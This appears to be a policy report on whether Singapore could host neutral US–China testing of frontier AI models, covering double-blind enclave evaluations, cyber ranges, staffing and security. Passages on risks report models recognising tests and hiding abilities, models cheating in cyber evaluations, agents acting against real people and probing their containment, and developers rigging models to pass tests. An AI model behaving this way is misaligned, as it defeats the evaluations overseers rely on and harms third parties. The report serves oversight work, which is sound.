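In 2025 these areas included risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, lessons about how developers manage risk, and some research on dangerous capabilities. The 2026 edition adds several more, among them:

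- filters that keep material such as bioweapon protocols out of training data
- ways to manage the risks of open-weight models
- standards for how agents identify themselves and communicate
- hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip that can prove what it is running without revealing the owner's secrets.

The idea comes largely from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, one of the Consensus's lead writers, also co-wrote the paper, so the Consensus is not independent support for the idea.

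As one example, the paper cites the United States giving the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A test that Americans and Chinese could share would also need to benefit both countries and be simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information.

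Cooperating on many AI tests carries security risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons capabilities draw on information that matters to national security and that a partner could leak. Safety research can also make models more capable, perhaps helping the rival more, and someone could plant a backdoor in software that the two sides build together. They find two subjects particularly suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and mechanisms for verifying facts about AI systems.

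Tegmark and colleagues similarly wrote that a country may want to warn others if it finds that a new system could help criminals around the world, but that its methods for drawing out even more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. The 2026 edition calls better evaluations of dangerous capabilities a shared interest and does not repeat the caution about sensitive methods, but the problem remains. Testers have to try hard to draw out a model's most dangerous capabilities, or the model will look safer than it is. Each government therefore has the most reason to keep secret the methods that would make a shared test most informative.

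The safest areas of mutual interest, such as incident records and training-data filters, do not require anyone to test a rival's model. They would be easier to start with, but Washington and Beijing would learn little from them about the capabilities of each other's models.

### Risk thresholds and secure testing

A risk threshold is a level of danger that calls for specific action, such as adding safeguards or not releasing a model. Developers often define thresholds by evaluation results. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus call carefully defined thresholds an area of mutual interest. Both give the example of a model that can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk".

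Neither edition defines how much help is substantial. A tester would have to decide how well defended the target should be, how skilled the attacker is and how often the attack must succeed. The 2026 contributors still list practical thresholds as something for researchers to develop. They also note that some companies recently revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed earlier thresholds. If a company can move its own threshold, one that Americans and Chinese had agreed on would need some protection against either side moving it.

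The Singapore Consensus comes closest to describing a neutral laboratory in its section on secure evaluation infrastructure. It says outside testers need systems that let them examine a model thoroughly while protecting the developer's intellectual property. Ideally, testing would be double-blind, so that the tester cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the tests. It describes such systems as possible, but says researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs, and engineers have to build systems efficient enough to use.

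Much of this was already in the 2025 edition. Casper and Mindermann add that academics now firmly agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny, and that testers could build much more than anyone has put into practice. This is useful support for a host that wants more than query access. But the section is about a company and an outside auditor, who usually work under the same law and can settle a dispute in court. An American developer and a Chinese tester would not have that protection, and both would also have to trust the host country's government.

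The Singapore Consensus does deal with governments in its passage on hardware-enabled mechanisms. The contributors hope that countries could one day use these mechanisms to verify what is running on each other's chips, reliably enough to check that others are keeping an agreement. A host could use the same technology to show that it had tested the right model and run nothing else on the chips. The paper presents this as an engineering problem that still needs work, so a host could not rely on it yet.

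The 2026 contributors also made a less prominent recommendation that would be easier to adopt. They want every evaluation report to record the system's version, the environment, the tasks, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a real danger. This would help American and Chinese testers explain gaps like those in Singapore's joint exercises.

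### Reception and later proposals

*Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy website, welcomed the 2025 edition as a research roadmap and a common language for governments and developers. The praise is fair, but sharing a language is only a first step towards agreeing on how to test models.

The contributors admit that they drafted the 2026 edition in English and represent only some parts of the world. They also doubt that a lack of research is the main obstacle to safety. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's incidents and knew how to reduce them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. A better list of research priorities would not have prevented those incidents.

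Singapore's leaders have since taken up several of the same subjects. Tan Kiat How spoke in September about common ground on evaluation and incident reporting at a forum on China, according to Lee. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan later told the United Nations that countries need common rules and testing standards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of a new international institution. At a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

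These proposals may owe something to the Consensus, since IMDA helped run both meetings, but they could equally have come from Singapore's wider diplomacy. The same is true of the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. That agreement suggests the scientists were right to think the two governments could find a common interest in dealing with incidents.

### Would they accept the same test?

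American and Chinese scientists agree on what to study, which gives some reason to think they would also accept the same test. They now share a set of definitions, so an argument about whether a test is "valid" can start from the same meaning (how well it measures what it is supposed to measure). They have also named dangers that a host could start with because people on both sides take them seriously, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human authority.

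The personal contacts may be more useful than the definitions. American and Chinese testers would have to compare code and transcripts, as the three institutes did in the 2024 pilot, which would be easier with people they had already worked with. Singapore has also brought both sides together twice, with more Chinese companies the second time.

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus could agree on research priorities without having to reveal a model, give up a secret test or accept an embarrassing score. American and Chinese scientists could share those priorities and still disagree over a test that one side expects its model to fail.

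The contributors' views are also a poor guide to what their governments think, because people who travel to Singapore to discuss AI safety are probably more open to cooperation than most officials in Washington or Beijing. The Consensus is particularly weak evidence about Washington, since no American official contributed to it. The 2026 edition argues that framing AI as a race between great powers is not in the interest of any country's people, whereas the US Commerce Secretary used CAISI's comparison to announce that American AI dominates.

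Both editions also exclude AI policy. This probably made agreement easier, but it left out the questions most likely to cause trouble for a host, such as who sees the test results, whether to publish them and what happens to a model that fails.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul in 2024, and the American and British institutes collaborated when they tested a model jointly. The American and Chinese scientists collaborated on the Singapore Consensus, but their governments did not sign it, so it does not amount even to coordination between the two governments.

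The Consensus is therefore good evidence that American and Chinese scientists could write a test together, but weak evidence that their governments would accept the result. The organisers could find out more by asking the next meeting to design just one cyber evaluation, agree in advance on what score would cause concern, and try it on an open-weight model from each country. Neither government would have to release secret weights, and the organisers would learn something even if the participants couldn't agree on the score.

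## How could a host test a model without either side giving up its secrets?

A host could load an encrypted model and encrypted test questions into a sealed machine that neither the host's staff nor the other side can read, and release only the agreed results. Google and the Singapore AI Safety Institute did this successfully in 2026 with one of Google's smaller models. The method isn't ready for the largest American and Chinese models. The trial ran on a single chip, and it relied on American companies for the chips, the cloud service and the proof that nobody had tampered with the machine.

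### Weights and test questions

The developer's main secret is the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars. A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. Developers also guard the model's design and their training methods, which competitors could use.

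The tester's main secret is its questions. If a developer sees them, they may end up in the training data for its next model, by accident or on purpose. A high score would then show only that the model had seen the questions before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. A government's questions about weapons or hacking can also reveal what its experts know.

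Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something the other wants to keep secret. The tester wants to look inside the model. The developer wants to know that the tester is staying within agreed limits, which is hard to check without watching the test. Most outside testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse terms it dislikes, and the tester usually ends up with less protection. Neither the United States nor China would accept less protection than the other, because each has both models and tests to protect.

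### Query access, copied weights and sealed machines

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that query access can reveal dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, especially if the developer provides a version that doesn't refuse requests and lets the tester read the model's reasoning. But a tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on how skilfully it chooses them. Query access is also unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

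Query access also exposes the questions to the developer. Some developers promise not to keep them, but the tester has to trust them. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3, they held back their fully private questions and used a "semi-private" set, accepting that it might leak.

A developer can give the tester somewhat more access without handing over the weights. It can show the tester the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which makes scores more precise, or let the tester use its own data to retrain the model and bring out hidden abilities. This exposes more of the developer's secrets, because an expert can work out parts of a model's design from those probabilities.

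A tester with a copy of the weights on its own machines can examine everything, including the model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it works), and can retrain the model however it likes. Charnock and colleagues consider testing with this depth of access the most accurate, since some dangerous behaviours never show up in ordinary answers. This approach needs no new technology, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust the host with a complete copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form just so the tester could keep its questions secret.

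In theory, the simplest solution is a neutral host that sees both sides' secrets and keeps them. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, describes a trusted third party that protects the weights and makes sure the developer hasn't trained on the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar intermediary but warn that developers may not want to give up control. An American and a Chinese developer would also be putting their most valuable property in the same building, which would make it a prime target for espionage.

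Confidential computing is meant to make that much trust unnecessary. It uses chips that encrypt everything in their working memory, so the machine's owner can't read the data being processed. Engineers call this protected area a secure enclave. The chip's maker burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. As the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs a report listing the fingerprints. Users send their data only if the report matches the software they have inspected.

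The program that both sides approve determines what a tester can find this way. It could in principle read the model's activations or retrain the model, but in the 2026 trial it only sent the model questions and collected the answers. A sealed machine protects the questions better than query access does, but it doesn't automatically make the test deeper.

The protection fails if the secret numbers leak from the chip, or if the chip's maker and the machine's operator cheat together. Trask and colleagues assume the two have too little to gain from cheating. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial test but weaker for a test between rival states, because a government might order a chip maker to help. The trial used chips from Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies. Beijing would have good reason to worry about those chips, and Washington probably wouldn't trust a Chinese chip with an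 American model. Repeating the test on both kinds of chip wouldn't help, because a thief needs to read the model's weights only once. Each developer could run its model on chips from its own country, but that would put the other side's test questions at risk.

Mathematical proofs might eventually remove the need to trust the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined also assumed that the developer would see the whole test. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these proofs, confidential computing and other methods at a meeting in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

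### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 the British institute and Anthropic ran the first trial of a secure enclave, a sealed machine, for AI safety testing. They worked with OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software lets organisations compute on data that they can't see. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and a few public biology questions. Once they had loaded both into the enclave, the test took less than two hours. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents this as proof that a government and a company can agree on rules for a test and enforce them. The trial was a fair rehearsal, but it didn't put either party's secrets at risk.

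The 2026 trial tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret, on questions that were also secret. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. The questions came from the reserve set of MLCommons, an industry group, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

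According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. Trask and colleagues described the procedure in detail but published no scores.

The partners also had to handle secret code. A developer may not want to show how it runs its model, and a tester may not want to show how it scores the answers, yet each must be sure the other's code won't secretly send data out. PySyft lets both hide parts of their code. Software inside the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding lists of numbers, which can't send anything over a network.

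This safeguard was incomplete in the trial. Google's model depended on some of the company's private software, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so the testers couldn't have all the code inspected or restricted. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google also supplied the cloud service and the service that verified the machine's signed report, so the developer was vouching for the machine testing its model. AVERI could reasonably accept this arrangement with Google, but a Chinese government laboratory would not.

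The trial also ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models have trillions of parameters and need many such chips working together, with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues call this their next step. Encryption uses less than 5% of computing power. The slow part was settling the legal agreements and reviewing the code, which would presumably take much longer with two rival governments.

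The trial is a useful credential for Singapore because a government institute persuaded a leading American developer to run questions that the developer couldn't see. But Singapore took part as a tester on Google's cloud rather than hosting the machine, and no Chinese developer was involved.

### A double-blind test, step by step

The 2026 trial had one developer and one tester on each occasion, whereas an American–Chinese test would have two developers, two sets of tests and a host. It could work like this:

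1. The two governments and the host agree on the task areas, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They also agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, what counts as success and who will see which results.
2. Each developer chooses the version of its model to submit and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
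3. Each side submits the same number of tests and publishes their fingerprints. It could also let the other side read a random sample, which the host then drops from the test, so that both can judge whether the remaining tests are likely to be fair.
4. Both sides check the sealed machine's signed report and then send in their weights and tests in encrypted form. The software inside confirms that everything matches the published fingerprints.
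5. The machine runs every test on both models under the same conditions.
6. The software scores the answers by the agreed rules. This is easy when a task has a clear outcome, such as finding a hidden password. Written answers may need human graders, who would then see some of the secret material.
7. Both sides check the logs of the software, settings, running times and number of attempts. Complete logs would give away the tests, so each side sees a version without the other's questions.
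8. The host releases the agreed results and erases the machine.

The host needs very little power over the test. In PySyft's design, the party that starts the machine can switch it off but has no other privileges. If the host misused this power, for instance by stopping a test that was going badly for one side, both sides would see it.

Sealing the machine stops the host from monitoring tests as they run, which is a serious drawback when the tests are dangerous. In August 2026 the British institute (UK AISI) reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most of its work only after restricting internet access and monitoring the tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). To run such tests in a sealed machine, a host would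 have to put the whole simulated network inside it, along with a monitoring program that both sides had approved and that could stop a test automatically.

The governments should also agree on how long the test will last. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. With so little time, a tester can usually find only the obvious problems.

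### An invented example with 200 tasks

In an example with invented numbers, countries X and Y each submit a closed model and 100 hacking tasks. Model X completes 60% of the 200 tasks and Model Y completes 70%, so Model Y appears more dangerous. The host wants to know whether the 10-point gap might be due to chance, since a different set of tasks would have given slightly different scores.

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of tasks to another. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and n is the number of tasks, then:

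SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With pass rates of 0.6 and 0.7 on 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0012 + 0.00105), or about 4.7 points. The 95% interval is the measured gap of 10 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1 to 19 points. The data are therefore good evidence that Model Y is better at these tasks, but the size of its lead remains uncertain.

Now suppose that Y calls X's tasks biased and the host throws them out. Even if the pass rates on the remaining 100 tasks are still 60% and 70%, the standard error rises to 6.7 points and the interval runs from about −3 to 23. Because the interval includes zero, the host can no longer say with much confidence that the models differ. Y has removed a finding against its model without having to prove that the tasks were biased.

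The formula assumes that the two models' results are independent, but when both attempt the same tasks, the ones that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 17 points with 200 tasks, and to about 1 to 19 with 100. A host should therefore plan to compare the models task by task and choose the formula before anyone sees the scores.

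The dispute becomes harder if the two halves of the test disagree. The same overall scores could come from these results, again treated as independent:

| Tasks | Model X | Model Y | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from country X | 54% | 72% | 18 points | 5 to 31 |
| 100 from country Y | 66% | 68% | 2 points | −11 to 15 |
| All 200 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 1 to 19 |

Y would point out that its model looks much worse than X's only on X's tasks. But the difference between the two gaps is 16 points, with an interval from about −3 to 35, so the apparent bias might be due to chance. Each side would need to submit about 135 tasks, instead of 100, for the interval around a difference of this size to exclude zero.

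Even a larger test wouldn't show why the two halves give different results. X's experts might have picked tasks that suited their own model, or found a real danger that Y's experts had missed. The best protection is to publish the results for each half and agree beforehand that a gap between the models counts as established only if it appears in both. The host would often have no winner to announce under that rule, but that is better than announcing one that half the audience has reason to reject.

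### What could still go wrong

Testing a model in a sealed machine doesn't guarantee that the developer will sell the same model. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer has a commercial reason to submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one. The host can use fingerprints to prove which weights the machine tested. To check whether the developer released the same model, the host can put some of the same questions to the public version and see whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern. It would have to repeat this after major updates, and the result should lapse if the model changes too much. A host that serves only as a venue can record fingerprints but can't carry out these later checks, which need an operator.

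No such check would reveal a more dangerous model that a developer had kept for itself or its government. Finding one would require inspecting the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves its highest level of assurance for this sort of deception and suggests that American–Chinese agreements may one day need it. That level would include unannounced inspections, several independent teams of auditors and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026 the survey said this was not yet feasible but might become possible in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. A host should promise only that it tested the model it received.

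A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. Sealed machines could make this worse, because a simulated company with no link to the outside world may look unrealistic. The host should use realistic tasks and read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test. Better still, the approved program could look for those signs in the model's activations, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. None of these methods is certain to work. If the signs of recognition are strong, the host should report a low score as inconclusive instead of reassuring. The host must be a skilled operator to do any of this, because somebody has to design the checks and interpret the results.

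An AI developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail the dangerous ones, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars for official emissions tests. Volkswagen's software recognised a test from details such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel, and adjusted the engine to pass. The risk is greatest with questions from the developer's own government, which might share them with the developer. In the invented example, X's low score on its own country's tasks would raise the suspicion that this had happened.

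The best remedy is to make developers publish the fingerprints of their weights before anyone selects the questions. The host can then draw the questions at random from a much larger pool and never use them again. A host can manage this because it only has to keep the steps in order and draw fairly. However, secrecy also makes it harder for developers to help the testers. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. The two sides could reduce this problem by letting developers advise on practice tasks that won't appear in the test.

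Scores also depend on the tools around the model, as Singapore's tests with South Korea showed. If the host gives both models the same tools, it may favour the one whose developer trained it with similar software. If each developer brings its own, a higher score may only reflect better tools. A host should test the models both ways, with the same limits on time and computing power, and publish the two sets of scores separately. It could also give the work to two independent teams, as chemical weapons inspectors do when they split a sample between laboratories. All this requires an operator, though the governments could agree on much of the design in advance.

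A test might produce something too dangerous to publish, such as a working method of attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company and, in some cases, its regulator. When the test is between rivals, a model's full answers should go only to its developer, because the other government could use them as a weapon. That government would receive the score, the type of danger and the developer's deadline for fixing the problem. Written rules can cover most cases, but somebody has to decide the rest, including when to warn other countries whose systems are at risk. If the host makes those decisions, it is acting as a judge, even if it never says which model is safer.

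## Does Singapore have the staff, computing power and security for the hardest tests?

Singapore could pay for the hardest tests and rent the computing power for them, but little public evidence suggests that it has the specialists to run them. It would need far fewer specialists if it only provided the site. Security would be harder than staffing, because a host that held American and Chinese models would attract both countries' intelligence services.

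### What the hardest tests require

The hardest tests measure whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, so the people who design them have to know how real attackers work. Tests for cyber attacks need specialists who can break into well-defended networks themselves. Tests for biological weapons need scientists with enough laboratory experience to tell advice that would work from advice that only sounds right. The biological questions have to be kept secret from the public as well as the developers, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen could help a terrorist.

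Cyber testers also need practice networks, called cyber ranges, that a model can attack without harming anyone. Public hacking puzzles are a poor substitute because they are too simple and leave out much of the monitoring that a real attacker would have to evade (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Britain's AI Security Institute therefore builds its own ranges, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

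Testers need to give a model many attempts at a range because it may succeed only some of the time. "The Last Ones", an earlier British range, simulates an attack on a small company in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. If its true success rate was 30%, testers would have missed the danger 70% of the time with one attempt, but only about 3% of the time with ten.

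Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The AI Security Institute later showed that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, so a tester with little computing power could wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe. Staff also have to read the records of what each model did. In July 2026 the institute reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

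### Britain's test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

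| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. They had some advantages over a real attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The error makes the result somewhat less impressive, and in an American–Chinese test it would have given the side that did worse a good reason to demand a rerun.

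At the median prices, all 23 successful runs cost about $6,700, but the preparation took five months. The institute designed, built and secured the range with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the design. The institute then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. A host would therefore need to start building its range months before a model arrives.

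Ranges also go out of date quickly. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model can solve a range, the results no longer show which model is more dangerous, so a host would need a permanent team to build harder ranges.

### Staff and budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It puts its funding at £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

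Singapore does not appear to publish a headcount or an annual budget for its AI Safety Institute. The closest public figure is a S$50 million investment in the Digital Trust Centre, which leads the institute's technical work. CIO World Asia's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) reported that IMDA and the National Research Foundation provided the money. Singapore announced the investment before it had an AI safety institute, and the money also covers data privacy work, a testing ground for businesses and training for 100 researchers, according to OpenGov Asia. If the S$50 million was meant to last five years, it came to S$10 million a year. The British institute's £66 million is about S$110 million at S$1.70 to the pound, or 11 times as much.

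Singapore could close much of that gap. In January 2026 it announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities (The Nation Thailand, *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, 2026). That is about S$200 million a year over five years for everything from basic research to teaching, and an institute the size of Britain's would use more than half of that. But the AI plan is only about 3% of a S$37 billion national research budget (calculated from BABL AI's *Singapore Commits Over S$1 Billion to National AI R&D Plan*), so the main constraint is people rather than money.

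Singapore has AI safety researchers, but their published work is mostly about problems other than those the hardest tests cover. The Digital Trust Centre lists projects at two universities and A*STAR, the government's research agency, on subjects such as fairness, false statements and toxic images. One project, on how to verify a computation when some participants may be cheating, would be directly useful to a neutral host. None of the listed projects is about cyber attacks or biological weapons. Singapore may be working on these in secret, but that would do little to convince Washington or Beijing that it is competent.

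Specialists would most likely come from the rest of the government. The Cyber Security Agency could review a range, as the NCSC did in Britain. The armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service has cyber specialists, and DSO National Laboratories, the defence research organisation, works on biological defence. But these agencies also have good reasons to study foreign models for themselves, so Singapore would have to convince the United States and China that specialists on loan to a test would not report what they learned to their usual employers.

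Private firms could fill some of the gaps. Neo Research already tests named Chinese models in Singapore, though not on anything like Zero Energy. More testing firms may grow with the help of an accreditation scheme that IMDA announced in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes very demanding tests by a private company, in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

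### Computing power

How much computing power Singapore needs depends on who runs the models. A tester with only query access needs almost no chips, because the developer runs the model and charges for each token. A host that runs the model itself, whether in a sealed machine or on ordinary chips, needs enough memory to hold the weights.

The computing power needed is manageable. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more chips for the model's working memory. A host might want 100 chips to run several attempts at once. At an assumed $5 an hour per chip, renting them for 30 days would cost $360,000, much less than a team of specialists costs in a year.

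Singapore has a National Supercomputing Centre for public research, but many researchers share it, so secret weights would be safer on a separate group of chips. Commercial data centres could provide the space and power. In 2024, those in Singapore already housed cloud services for Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Alibaba and China Telecom, according to an article published by Singapore EDB, the country's investment promotion agency. Britain has far more public computing power, and its institute has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of it. But the institute does a lot of research besides testing, and a host that compared a few models a year could manage with much less.

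The host would also have to decide whether to give each model the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. A 100-million-token run on a British cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Equal tokens would show which model does better per attempt, while equal money would show what a criminal with a fixed budget could do. The two methods could rank the models differently, so the host should report both results.

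### Stolen weights and escaping agents

Even the British institute has struggled to keep its tests under control. It paused its riskiest cyber tests because of an incident it discovered on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Agents had used the internet to act against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI says several of its teams worked on the repairs with help from the NCSC.

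The same accident in Singapore could cause a diplomatic crisis. An American model might attack a Chinese company from a Singapore government network, and Beijing would have to take Singapore's word that nobody had intended it. A host should therefore cut its hardest tests off from the internet completely.

Britain's AI Security Institute has also found weaknesses by testing itself. It reports that it used frontier models to search its own cloud systems and found settings that left them less secure than they should have been. In another trial, an agent that the institute had confined to an isolated environment still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. The institute deserves credit for publishing these findings, and a less experienced host should expect similar weaknesses.

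Stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights is harder than containing an AI agent. A spy could bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or break in through the building's other systems. Confidential computing would limit what a dishonest employee could read, but Singapore would still need a guarded site, inspected hardware and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone. Outsiders would struggle to judge how well Singapore could do this because governments keep the details of their counter-espionage secret, so Washington and Beijing would probably insist on inspecting the site themselves.

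### What Singapore could buy within a year

With enough money, Singapore could have the chips, a secure room and a first cyber range within a year. The British institute built its Zero Energy range in only five months, although it had built others before. Singapore could hire an outside firm to help, as Britain did with SpecterOps, but SpecterOps is American. If an American firm built the range, China would want its own experts to inspect it, and they would then know its weak points. Singapore could get around this by having the firm build many networks and picking one at random for the test.

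Experience with unreleased models takes longer to acquire because it depends on developers granting access. The British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so Britain has had at least two years of practice. Even Britain's access is not guaranteed. In September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the institute has no legal power to demand it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Singapore is at an earlier stage. In October its minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI companies for more transparency, according to AsiaOne's *Govt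 seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

Singapore could get some of the practice it needs without anyone's permission. In July the British institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Singapore's testers could run DeepSeek V4-Pro and other open-weight models that Britain has tested, then compare their results with Britain's. If Singapore's scores were much lower, its testers would know they were failing to draw out what the models could do.

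No security clearance exists that both the United States and China accept, and a tester cleared by one would be suspect to the other. Singapore could vet its own staff, but both governments would still have to trust that vetting. The practical answer is to arrange the work so that no single employee can see either side's secrets.

### If Singapore only provided the site

As far as staff are concerned, Singapore arguably doesn't need its own version of the British institute if it serves only as a venue, because the Americans and Chinese would bring their own testers and practice networks. Singapore wouldn't need biologists who can write questions about pathogens, and it wouldn't matter much that its institute has never built anything like Zero Energy.

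Security would be no easier, though. The site would hold both sides' secrets, and some of the visiting testers might work for intelligence services. Singapore would also be responsible for any attack a model launched from its territory, so it would need people who could recognise an attack and shut the model down.

A venue would need some technical judgement too. If a setup error like the one in Zero Energy gave one model a head start, the American and Chinese teams might disagree about whether the run should count, and a host that didn't understand the error could not help them settle it. About a dozen good security engineers would probably be enough for this work, and Singapore could plausibly find them within a year.

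## Would Washington and Beijing let their models be tested abroad?

A host could already test many American and Chinese models without asking either government, because the developers have released them. Testing a closed model before its release would require the developer's consent and, in practice, probably that of the developer's government. Neither government appears to have banned foreign safety testing as such, but both can stop a model from leaving the country, as Washington did overnight in June 2026.

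### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its two newest models, Fable 5, which was on general sale, and the more powerful Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

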